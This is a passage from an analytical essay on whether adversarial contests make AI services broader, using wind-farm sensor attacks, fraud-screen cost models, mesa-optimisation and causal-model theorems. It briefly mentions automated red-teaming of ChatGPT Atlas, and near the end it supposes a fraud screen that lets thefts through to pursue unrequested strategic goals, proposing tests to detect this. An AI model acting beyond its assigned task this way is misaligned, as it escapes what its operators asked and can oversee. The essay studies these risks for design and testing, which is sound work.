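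Like CAPTCHA-solving programs, the attacker improves partly because of advances made outside the contest. OpenAI expects it to improve whenever the company's general models do. Real attackers can also use better models as they appear, so Atlas's defenders have to keep up with progress in AI as well as with their opponents' ingenuity.

### Two turbines with false readings

Wind-farm control is a much narrower service, and so far it has faced attackers only in simulation. A turbine slows the air behind it, so the next turbine produces less power. A central controller can turn the front turbine slightly away from the wind so that its wake misses the one behind. The front turbine then produces a little less power, but the farm as a whole can produce more. However, the controller relies on sensors, which can be faulty, and a hacker could falsify their readings.

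Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained controllers for a simulated pair of turbines, along with attackers that altered the sensor readings. The attacker could, for example, shift the reported wind direction by up to 10 degrees and the wind speed by up to 4 metres a second, but only gradually. The controller's reward was the farm's gain in power over a farm that doesn't steer its wakes. If steering raised output from 1 megawatt to 1.08, the controller's reward was 0.08 and the attacker's was −0.08.

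They compared three ways of training the two sides:

| Setup | Whom the controller trains against | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Latest opponent only | The newest attacker, with all earlier ones discarded | Produced the most robust single controller, but quality swung widely between rounds |
| All past opponents | Every earlier attacker and ordinary sensor noise, chosen at random | Did best with accurate sensors and with ordinary noise in nearly every round, then forgot how to work with accurate sensors after round 8 |
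| Both sides at once | An attacker that learns at the same time | Appeared to settle with the attacker on top |

Under the worst attack it faced, the best controller from the first setup still produced 7.9% more power than a farm without steering. A controller trained only on random sensor noise lost 39% under its worst attack. In one case the false readings made it command angles that would probably have broken a real turbine.

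This seems to contradict the evidence for continuing to train against past opponents. One possible reason is the drawback that Nolfi and Floreano saw in the hall of fame, since each round had 250,000 training steps in total, and more opponents meant fewer steps against each on average.

The way the winners were chosen may matter more. Quick and colleagues picked the controller with the best average result against the trained attackers from each setup's whole series. This favours a setup whose results vary widely, because it needs only one good round. The winner came from round 7. By round 9, the same setup's controller had lost the ability to run the farm with accurate sensors, so an operator who always installed the newest version would have had a much worse service. Quick and colleagues also warn that a run with different random starting conditions would almost certainly give different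 results, and they tested everything on only five wind patterns.

A controller that learned nothing from attackers did surprisingly well. It calculated the best turbine angles from a physical model of the wind, and it was excellent when its sensors were accurate. Several attackers wiped out its gains, but none could push its output below that of a farm without steering, because the researchers had built it so that false readings could mislead its calculations without turning the turbines away from the true wind. This assumes a lot about what a hacker can't reach. Still, the fixed limit on what the controller could do kept its output from falling below that level under any attack on its sensors, including attacks nobody had trained against.

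The contest gave the best controller a wider range within its own task, but that task was still steering two turbines in wind of 6 to 7 metres a second blowing almost straight along the row. The researchers didn't test it on anything else.

### How much four cases can show

None of these four cases clearly shows a narrow service becoming a general one. The arms race in trading escalated, as did the one over CAPTCHAs until the defenders changed the contest. In the wind-farm study, skills appeared and disappeared between rounds. Atlas is too recent and has been measured too little to classify.

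That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only the trading and CAPTCHA contests have lasted for many years. If half of all long contests produced general services, two picked at random would both fail to do so 25% of the time. If one in five did, both would fail 64% of the time. Spam filtering would be a reasonable third case, since the filters still only sort mail after three decades of spammers adapting to them. Content moderation is harder to use as evidence, because companies combine software with human reviewers and say little about which part adapts when users invent new code words.

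The cases aren't a random sample either. I could include only those that somebody documented, which depends partly on what people can measure and are willing to reveal. Speed is easy to measure, so races in speed are well documented. A defender that has learned something broad about its opponents has good reason to keep it secret, and banks are as secretive about their fraud rules as websites are about their signals. A service whose opponents gave up years ago may never have been studied.

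No one appears to have published a transfer test like the one on the hide-and-seek agents for a service with real adversaries, even in the two longest contests. Transfer to other tasks is the kind of generality that would matter most. Aquilina and colleagues could measure trading races to the microsecond, but their data can't show whether a firm's systems had become better at anything besides trading.

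## What decides between broadening and settling

The fastest trading systems stay narrow because considering more would make them trade too late. Most services have more time, so their choice between a specialist and a generalist depends on how often their opponents change and how long they take to catch up. A simple model with made-up numbers shows how much each factor matters.

### When a generalist pays for itself

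Suppose a bank can run one of two fraud screens. The specialist knows only the current kind of fraud. When fraudsters switch to a new kind, it loses an extra L per week until the bank has retrained it, which takes d weeks. If the fraudsters switch every T weeks, the extra loss averages dL/T per week. The generalist stops new kinds of fraud as well as old ones, but it always costs c per week more than an up-to-date specialist, perhaps because it turns away more honest customers. The generalist is therefore cheaper if

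dL/T > c.

With L = 100, d = 2 and c = 15, all in thousands of pounds or in weeks, the two screens cost the same when T = 200/15, or about 13 weeks:

| Weeks between switches | Specialist's extra cost per week | Generalist's extra cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 15 |
| 8 | 25 | 15 |
| 13.3 | 15 | 15 |
| 26 | 7.7 | 15 |
| 52 | 3.8 | 15 |

How fast the bank can retrain matters as much as how fast the fraudsters switch. If retraining took six months, the generalist would win against anyone who switched more than once in three years. If it took one night, the generalist would win only against fraudsters who switched about once a week. Nolfi and Floreano's robots kept to simple strategies because they, too, could re-adapt quickly.

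The model treats T as fixed, but fraudsters often switch because the bank has blocked them. Faster retraining can therefore make them switch sooner, which reduces its benefit. Suppose they need five weeks to find a new scheme after being blocked. With d = 2, they switch every seven weeks and the specialist loses about 29 a week. If the bank halved its retraining time and T stayed at seven, the loss would fall to 14, and the specialist would become slightly cheaper than the generalist. But the fraudsters would now switch every six weeks, so the loss would fall only to 17 and the generalist would still be cheaper.

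Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution in a Changing Environment*, studied a fuller version of this comparison. Their population contains specialists suited to the current environment, generalists that reproduce more slowly but at the same rate in every environment, and poorly adapted individuals. Each environmental change turns some specialists into poorly adapted individuals. When mutations are rare, specialists dominate under slow change, and their share falls gradually as change speeds up. At a certain speed, generalists suddenly go from absent to the majority. So a long record of specialists doing well is weak evidence that they would still do well if opponents changed slightly faster.

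Both models assume that a generalist is available, but evolution or training has to find one, and very fast change can prevent this. According to *Roadmap on biology in time varying environments*, change has to be slow enough for a population to accumulate the mutations that make a generalist, and fast enough that the generalist doesn't specialise again. In an experiment described in *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist in a seasonal source*, mites alternated between wheat and brome, a grass on which they couldn't survive for long. Theory predicted generalists, but the mites died out, though more slowly than mites kept on brome alone. Other experiments of this kind have had mixed results, including generalists that outdid specialists in every environment.

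### The cost of generalism can change

The cost c is also hard to measure, even in biology. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, review decades of attempts to measure it in viruses and other organisms. Performance on one host is sometimes negatively correlated with performance on another, sometimes positively correlated, and sometimes uncorrelated.

One explanation is that generalism often requires no trade-off at first. A poorly adapted organism can improve at everything at once, and it has to give something up only when it nears the best its biology allows. Visher and Boots cite an experiment in which generalists initially adapted to several foods as fast as specialists did, then fell behind. A new fraud model may similarly improve on every kind of fraud with each retraining, which would make its developers too optimistic about c.

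Generalism can also be hard to maintain without any direct trade-off. While a parasite lives on one host, selection doesn't preserve its abilities on others, so harmful mutations to those abilities accumulate. This is close to what Benford and Lehre called forgetting. It suggests that part of c is the practice needed to keep old abilities, which a bank could provide by regularly training on old fraud.

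How far a generalist can fall behind specialists before they take over depends on the contest. In the models that Visher and Boots describe, with two kinds of host, specialists evolve if a generalist does less than half as well on each host as that host's own specialist. A generalist can therefore do fairly poorly on each host without losing out to specialists, because it has twice as many hosts.

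### A library of specialists

A bank doesn't have to choose between one specialist and one generalist. It could keep all its old specialists and bring one back when its kind of fraud returns. Suppose this library costs 3 a week to maintain, and a share r of the fraudsters' switches are to schemes the bank has seen before. Only new schemes require retraining, so the cost per week is

(1 − r)dL/T + 3.

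If fraudsters switch schemes every four weeks, a single specialist costs 50 a week and the generalist costs 15. A library of specialists costs 8 if nine in ten switches are to old schemes, but 28 if only half are. The library and the generalist cost the same when 76% of switches are to old schemes. A library is therefore most useful when fraudsters keep returning to old schemes.

The calculation assumes that the bank recognises an old scheme immediately. If the bank takes half a week to identify it, the library costs 15.5 a week, slightly more than the generalist, even when every scheme is an old one. COvolve had a more severe version of this problem because it chose among its stored policies without observing the environment.

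The immune system is a natural library of this kind. According to *Theoretical analysis of the evolution of immune memory*, remembering past infections is most useful when the pathogens change from one host generation to the next but the same strains come back within a host's lifetime. Against a few pathogens that never change, inherited resistance may take fewer resources. *Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory* compares memory that matches one pathogen closely with looser memory that recognises its relatives. Close matches work very well against slow-changing pathogens such as chickenpox, but fail against fast-changing ones such as influenza. Looser memory covers more pathogens but is less effective. The best immune system for a wide mix of pathogens keeps both.

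A bank could do the same by using its library for old schemes and a generalist only while it retrains for new ones. In the example where half the switches are to new schemes, the generalist would run for two weeks in every eight. That costs about 4 a week, or 7 including the library, which is less than half the cost of using the generalist all the time. This assumes the bank can tell at once that a scheme is new.

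### The same conditions in earlier contests

The model covers the cost of generalism, the speed of change and the defender's memory. In the contests described so far, the opponents' memory, the richness of the contest, the resources available and the freedom to change the rules also affected the outcome:

| Condition | A case that favoured breadth or escalation | A case that favoured narrow or stable strategies |
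|---|---|---|
| Cost of generalism | In Lopez Pascua and colleagues' model, both sides evolve the widest range when resistance is cheap | Trading firms keep their fastest chips simple because a larger system would be too slow |
| Speed of change | AdA met new rules in every task, so it learned to adapt within a task | Predator and prey robots could quickly readapt to each opponent |
| Opponents' memory | Avida parasites that kept old abilities drove hosts to harder functions | Hosts that faced one parasite at a time did no better than hosts with none |
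| Richness of the contest | Language models learned more from 23 families of games than from four | Checkers has a known strategy that never loses |
| Resources | Signs of an arms race appeared in five of six bacterial communities with rich food, but in only two of six with poor food | Tencent's small StarCraft league settled on a few early attacks |
| Freedom to change the rules | CAPTCHA operators began using many kinds of evidence | Trading firms couldn't change how exchanges process orders, so they kept competing on speed |

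The conditions interact, and some can favor either broadening or settling. More computing power helps a developer train a broad model, but it also makes retraining faster, which helps specialists. Allowing AlphaStar more actions per minute made it weaker.

A richer contest doesn't always keep an arms race going either. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) reports that adding competing species moved *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its virus away from an arms race and towards fluctuation. But *Community Complexity Does Not Weaken Pairwise Coevolution in a Soil Bacterial Community* reports that, in a later ten-week experiment, a complex community did not weaken coevolution between two competing soil bacteria.

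### Varied tasks and learned search

The discussion so far concerns range. A bolder claim is that enough pressure produces abilities that are useful outside the contest, such as planning. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give one argument for this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They ask when training will produce a mesa-optimiser, meaning a system that itself searches through possible actions for one that scores well on some internal objective.

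In their model, training has a fixed amount of effort, P, to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. It can spend this effort directly on finding good responses, so that each situation gets P/N. Or it can spend some amount, f(x), on building a system that does x units of searching whenever it runs. The system can apply the whole of x to whatever situation it is in, so each situation gets

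(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x², a formula chosen here only for illustration. The best choice of x then depends on the number of situations:

| Situations | Best amount of search, x | Training effort spent on building the search | Effort per situation | Effort per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 25% | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 5 |

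As the number of situations grows, training a system to search becomes the better option. Fraud seems to fit this pattern, since new schemes keep appearing. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting people may require reasoning about how they plan, and that a system could use that ability to make its own plans. This may apply to fraud too, since fraudsters plan.

However, N counts only situations that need completely different responses, so a thousand variations on five scams may count as little more than five. Time limits also work against search, because a screen that must answer in a fraction of a second has little time to look ahead. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour rules worked out in advance during training. They expect a penalty on size to favour search, because search is a compact way to store many responses. They also suggest that restricting tasks,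 perhaps by using many separate services like Drexler's, could make learned search less likely.

Search doesn't make a system general either. AlphaZero searches extremely well, but each of its networks plays only one game. Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical considerations instead of examples because they expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies suggesting that networks trained without a built-in planner may learn to plan. It is still unclear whether a fraud contest would produce such a network.

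### Robustness and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that seems to support the bolder claim more directly. If an agent makes good decisions, with small regret, across a large enough set of changes to the process that produces its data, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that process. The smaller the regret, the more accurate the model.

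The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank 9 and blocking an honest payment costs 1, so the best policy is to block when the chance of fraud exceeds 10%. A researcher wants to know how likely fraud becomes after a certain data breach. She tells the bank's fraud screen that a share q of payments come from customers in the breach and the rest are certainly honest. If an optimal screen starts blocking when q reaches 25%, the chance of fraud among the breached customers must be 10%/25%, or 40%. With enough such questions, she could reconstruct all the causes and effects that bear on the bank's losses.

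If a contest made a fraud screen robust to almost every change in how fraud works, the screen would contain a causal model of fraud. Richens and Everitt also show that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions for other goals that depend on the same variables. This result gives good reason to expect the screen to help detect money laundering, which is a new task in the same setting, but not to help find software flaws, because the model covers only the variables that affect the bank's losses.

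The theorem also shows only that robustness implies a causal model, not that competition produces robustness. KataGo, for example, kept losing to new arrangements of stones, so competition hadn't made it as robust as the theorem assumes. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, whereas blocking payments makes fraudsters change their methods. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but haven't proved it.

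Richens and colleagues' later paper deals with an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging world. If it can reliably achieve goals with up to n steps, its policy must contain a model of how the world responds to its actions. The error in each predicted probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. If P is 50% and δ is 0.1, the guaranteed error is at most 24 percentage points for goals of up to 11 steps, and 7 points for goals of up to 101 steps. They tested this in a small simulated world with 20 states and recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

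This result applies poorly to a fraud screen, which has one goal and faces opponents who hide and change. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its action needs no model of how the world works. A screen that scores payments one at a time is close to that case, but a system that tries to minimise losses over a year is not.

They also suggest that ordinary goals in a world without rivals may be enough to explain abilities that others attribute to social complexity. If so, the variety and length of an agent's tasks matter more than whether it has opponents.

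### Agents and tools

The essayist Gwern makes an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool gives information or advice and leaves the action to a person, while an agent acts for itself. If a person takes up half of a trading system's decision time, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. In chess teams of humans and programs, the human partner helped for years, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* adds that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them.

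Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which outside tools to use. It can also behave like a tool by not acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile.

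In a fraud screen, being able to do more has drawbacks, which c represents in the model. An agent that could do everything a tool does would still have more to learn and more ways to fail, and it would give attackers more ways in, as ChatGPT Atlas does. Many of the actions Gwern describes, such as choosing training examples, also give a system no power outside its own training.

High-speed trading is perhaps the best evidence for Gwern's economic argument, since firms removed people from trading decisions to gain speed. But it also shows that an autonomous system can be very narrow, because the chips trade without human approval and can do nothing else. So the argument is a good reason to expect services to act with less supervision, but a weak reason to expect them to become general. Drexler expected people to hand over tactics but keep strategy, which is compatible with the argument as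 long as the strategic decisions aren't urgent.

### A time-shift test for a service

An operator can test whether a particular service is broadening or settling, which theory can't determine. The operator saves each version of the service, and each generation of attackers where possible, then runs every saved version against every saved generation. This is the biologists' time-shift test, with versions of the service in place of hosts and past attackers in place of parasites.

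Two invented tables show what a fraud team might find. The numbers are the percentage of fraud stopped. In the first table, the contest has escalated:

| | Year 1 attackers | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 model | 70 | 45 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Year 2 model | 88 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| Year 3 model | 95 | 88 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Year 4 model | 97 | 95 | 88 | 70 | 45 |
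| Year 5 model | 98 | 97 | 95 | 88 | 70 |

In the second, the fraudsters have rotated through three schemes:

| | Year 1 attackers | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 model | 70 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Year 2 model | 50 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Year 3 model | 20 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Year 4 model | 70 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Year 5 model | 50 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 70 |

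In both tables, each year's model stops 70% of that year's fraud, so the bank's annual figures would be identical. Each column shows how successive models do against the same attackers. Going down a column, the numbers only rise in the first table, as in a biological arms race, but rise and fall in the second.

*Co‐evolutionary dynamics between a defensive microbe and a pathogen* reports an example of fluctuation in living bacteria. *Enterococcus faecalis* evolved alongside the pathogen *Staphylococcus aureus*, whose growth it suppresses. *E. faecalis* from the fourth and eighth rounds suppressed the pathogen better than *E. faecalis* from the fifth, so the researchers concluded that the same types had become common, then rare, then common again.

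The result also depends on which dates are compared. If the fraud team compared only years 1 and 2 in the second table, the newer model would stop 50% of the older fraud and the older model only 20% of the newer, which looks like escalation. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* warns that fluctuation can look like steady change over a short period. If the team compared only years 1 and 4, every number would be 70%, suggesting no change. Penczykowski and colleagues recommend using several time points across the period in which change is likely. They describe a study of water fleas and their parasites from lake sediment, whose layers may have been too far apart in time to show rapid co-evolution.

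The same tables can show broadening if the team tracks how well each model does against the next year's attackers. In the first table this figure is always 45%, so each new model is as vulnerable to the next year's fraud as the last one was. A rise from 45% to 50%, 58% and 65% would suggest that the models were getting better at stopping fraud that didn't exist when the bank trained them. The figure could also rise because the fraudsters had become less inventive, so the team should test each model against attackers newly hired to beat it.

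Recorded transactions can fill in only part of such a table. For the rest, the bank could hire people to attack each version using only the methods of a given year. A company that trains its own automated attacker, as OpenAI does for Atlas, can do this more easily because it can save every version of the attacker. Outside progress complicates the results in both cases. If year 5 attackers have much better general software, an old model may fail against them for reasons unrelated to the contest, so the team should also test year 1 methods with year 5 software.

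### Probes on unrelated tasks

The time-shift test measures range, but transfer requires tasks that the contest never included. The team could freeze each saved version, give it a small, fixed amount of extra training on a new task, and record its score. For a fraud screen, suitable tasks might be:

- finding money laundering in the same payments;
- predicting which merchants will soon go bankrupt;
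- detecting faults in records from a factory, which have nothing to do with payments.

As in the hide-and-seek tests, each probe needs a comparison model, here one of the same size trained on as much payment data but without fraudsters who adapt to it. Suppose the year 1 screen finds 30% of money-laundering cases and the year 5 screen finds 42%. If the comparison model improved from 30% to 41%, almost all of the gain came from extra data.

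Other probes could test for the strategic behaviour that worried Drexler. The team could build test cases in which letting a small theft through would reveal how a gang works and prevent a larger theft later. A screen that scores payments one at a time should block the small theft anyway. If a later version began to allow such thefts, while still blocking similar ones that revealed nothing, it would be doing something its developers hadn't asked for. A single allowed theft could be a mistake, so the test would need many cases of each kind.

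### What designers can change

A designer who wants a narrow service can limit its capacity, which raises c in the model. If c doubles to 30, the generalist wins only when fraudsters switch more often than once every 6.7 weeks. The limit also increases losses to fast-changing opponents. By Hubinger and colleagues' argument, a limit on running time should discourage learned search, while a limit on size could encourage it.

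A library of specialists lets the system handle many schemes while each model stays narrow. But someone has to maintain and test models that may not be needed for years, and the library doesn't help against a new scheme. Sharing one library among many banks would save money and let each bank use what the others learned, but it would also give fraudsters a larger target. Penczykowski and colleagues describe the same problem in farming. If a widely planted crop variety relies on a single resistance gene, a fungus that overcomes the gene can infect every field of that variety. A strain of stem rust found in Uganda in 1999 can overcome the resistance of most of the world's wheat varieties.

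Designers can also reset a service. AlphaStar's developers reset its exploiters to keep them trying new attacks, whereas a bank might reset its screen to keep it from accumulating abilities nobody intended. At each retraining, the bank would return to a fixed starting model and train it on selected data. This takes longer and risks losing old skills that the data don't cover. If retraining took three weeks instead of two, the break-even point would move from 13 weeks to 20, making a generalist worthwhile against slower opponents. Resets therefore increase the pressure for breadth that the bank may be trying to avoid.

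Changing the rules can be more effective than improving the screen. If a bank held first payments to a new recipient for a day, it could recover some of the money from frauds that its screen missed. If this halved L, the break-even point would again fall to 6.7 weeks. Honest customers would face delays, as traders do when an exchange slows its market. Fraudsters would also look for kinds of theft that the delay didn't cover, so a new contest would begin even as the old one eased.

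The way a designer scores the service may matter most for strategic behaviour. Scoring each payment separately discourages it, but gives up whatever a system that planned across payments could have saved. The bank can recover some of that by leaving investigations of gangs to its fraud team, who are slower and cost more. It can also limit what the service can do, as Quick and colleagues did with their wind-farm controller. A screen that can only allow a payment, block it or pass it to a person can't set a trap for anyone, however much it has learned about fraudsters. But it also can't respond in ways its designers left out, even when those would have worked.
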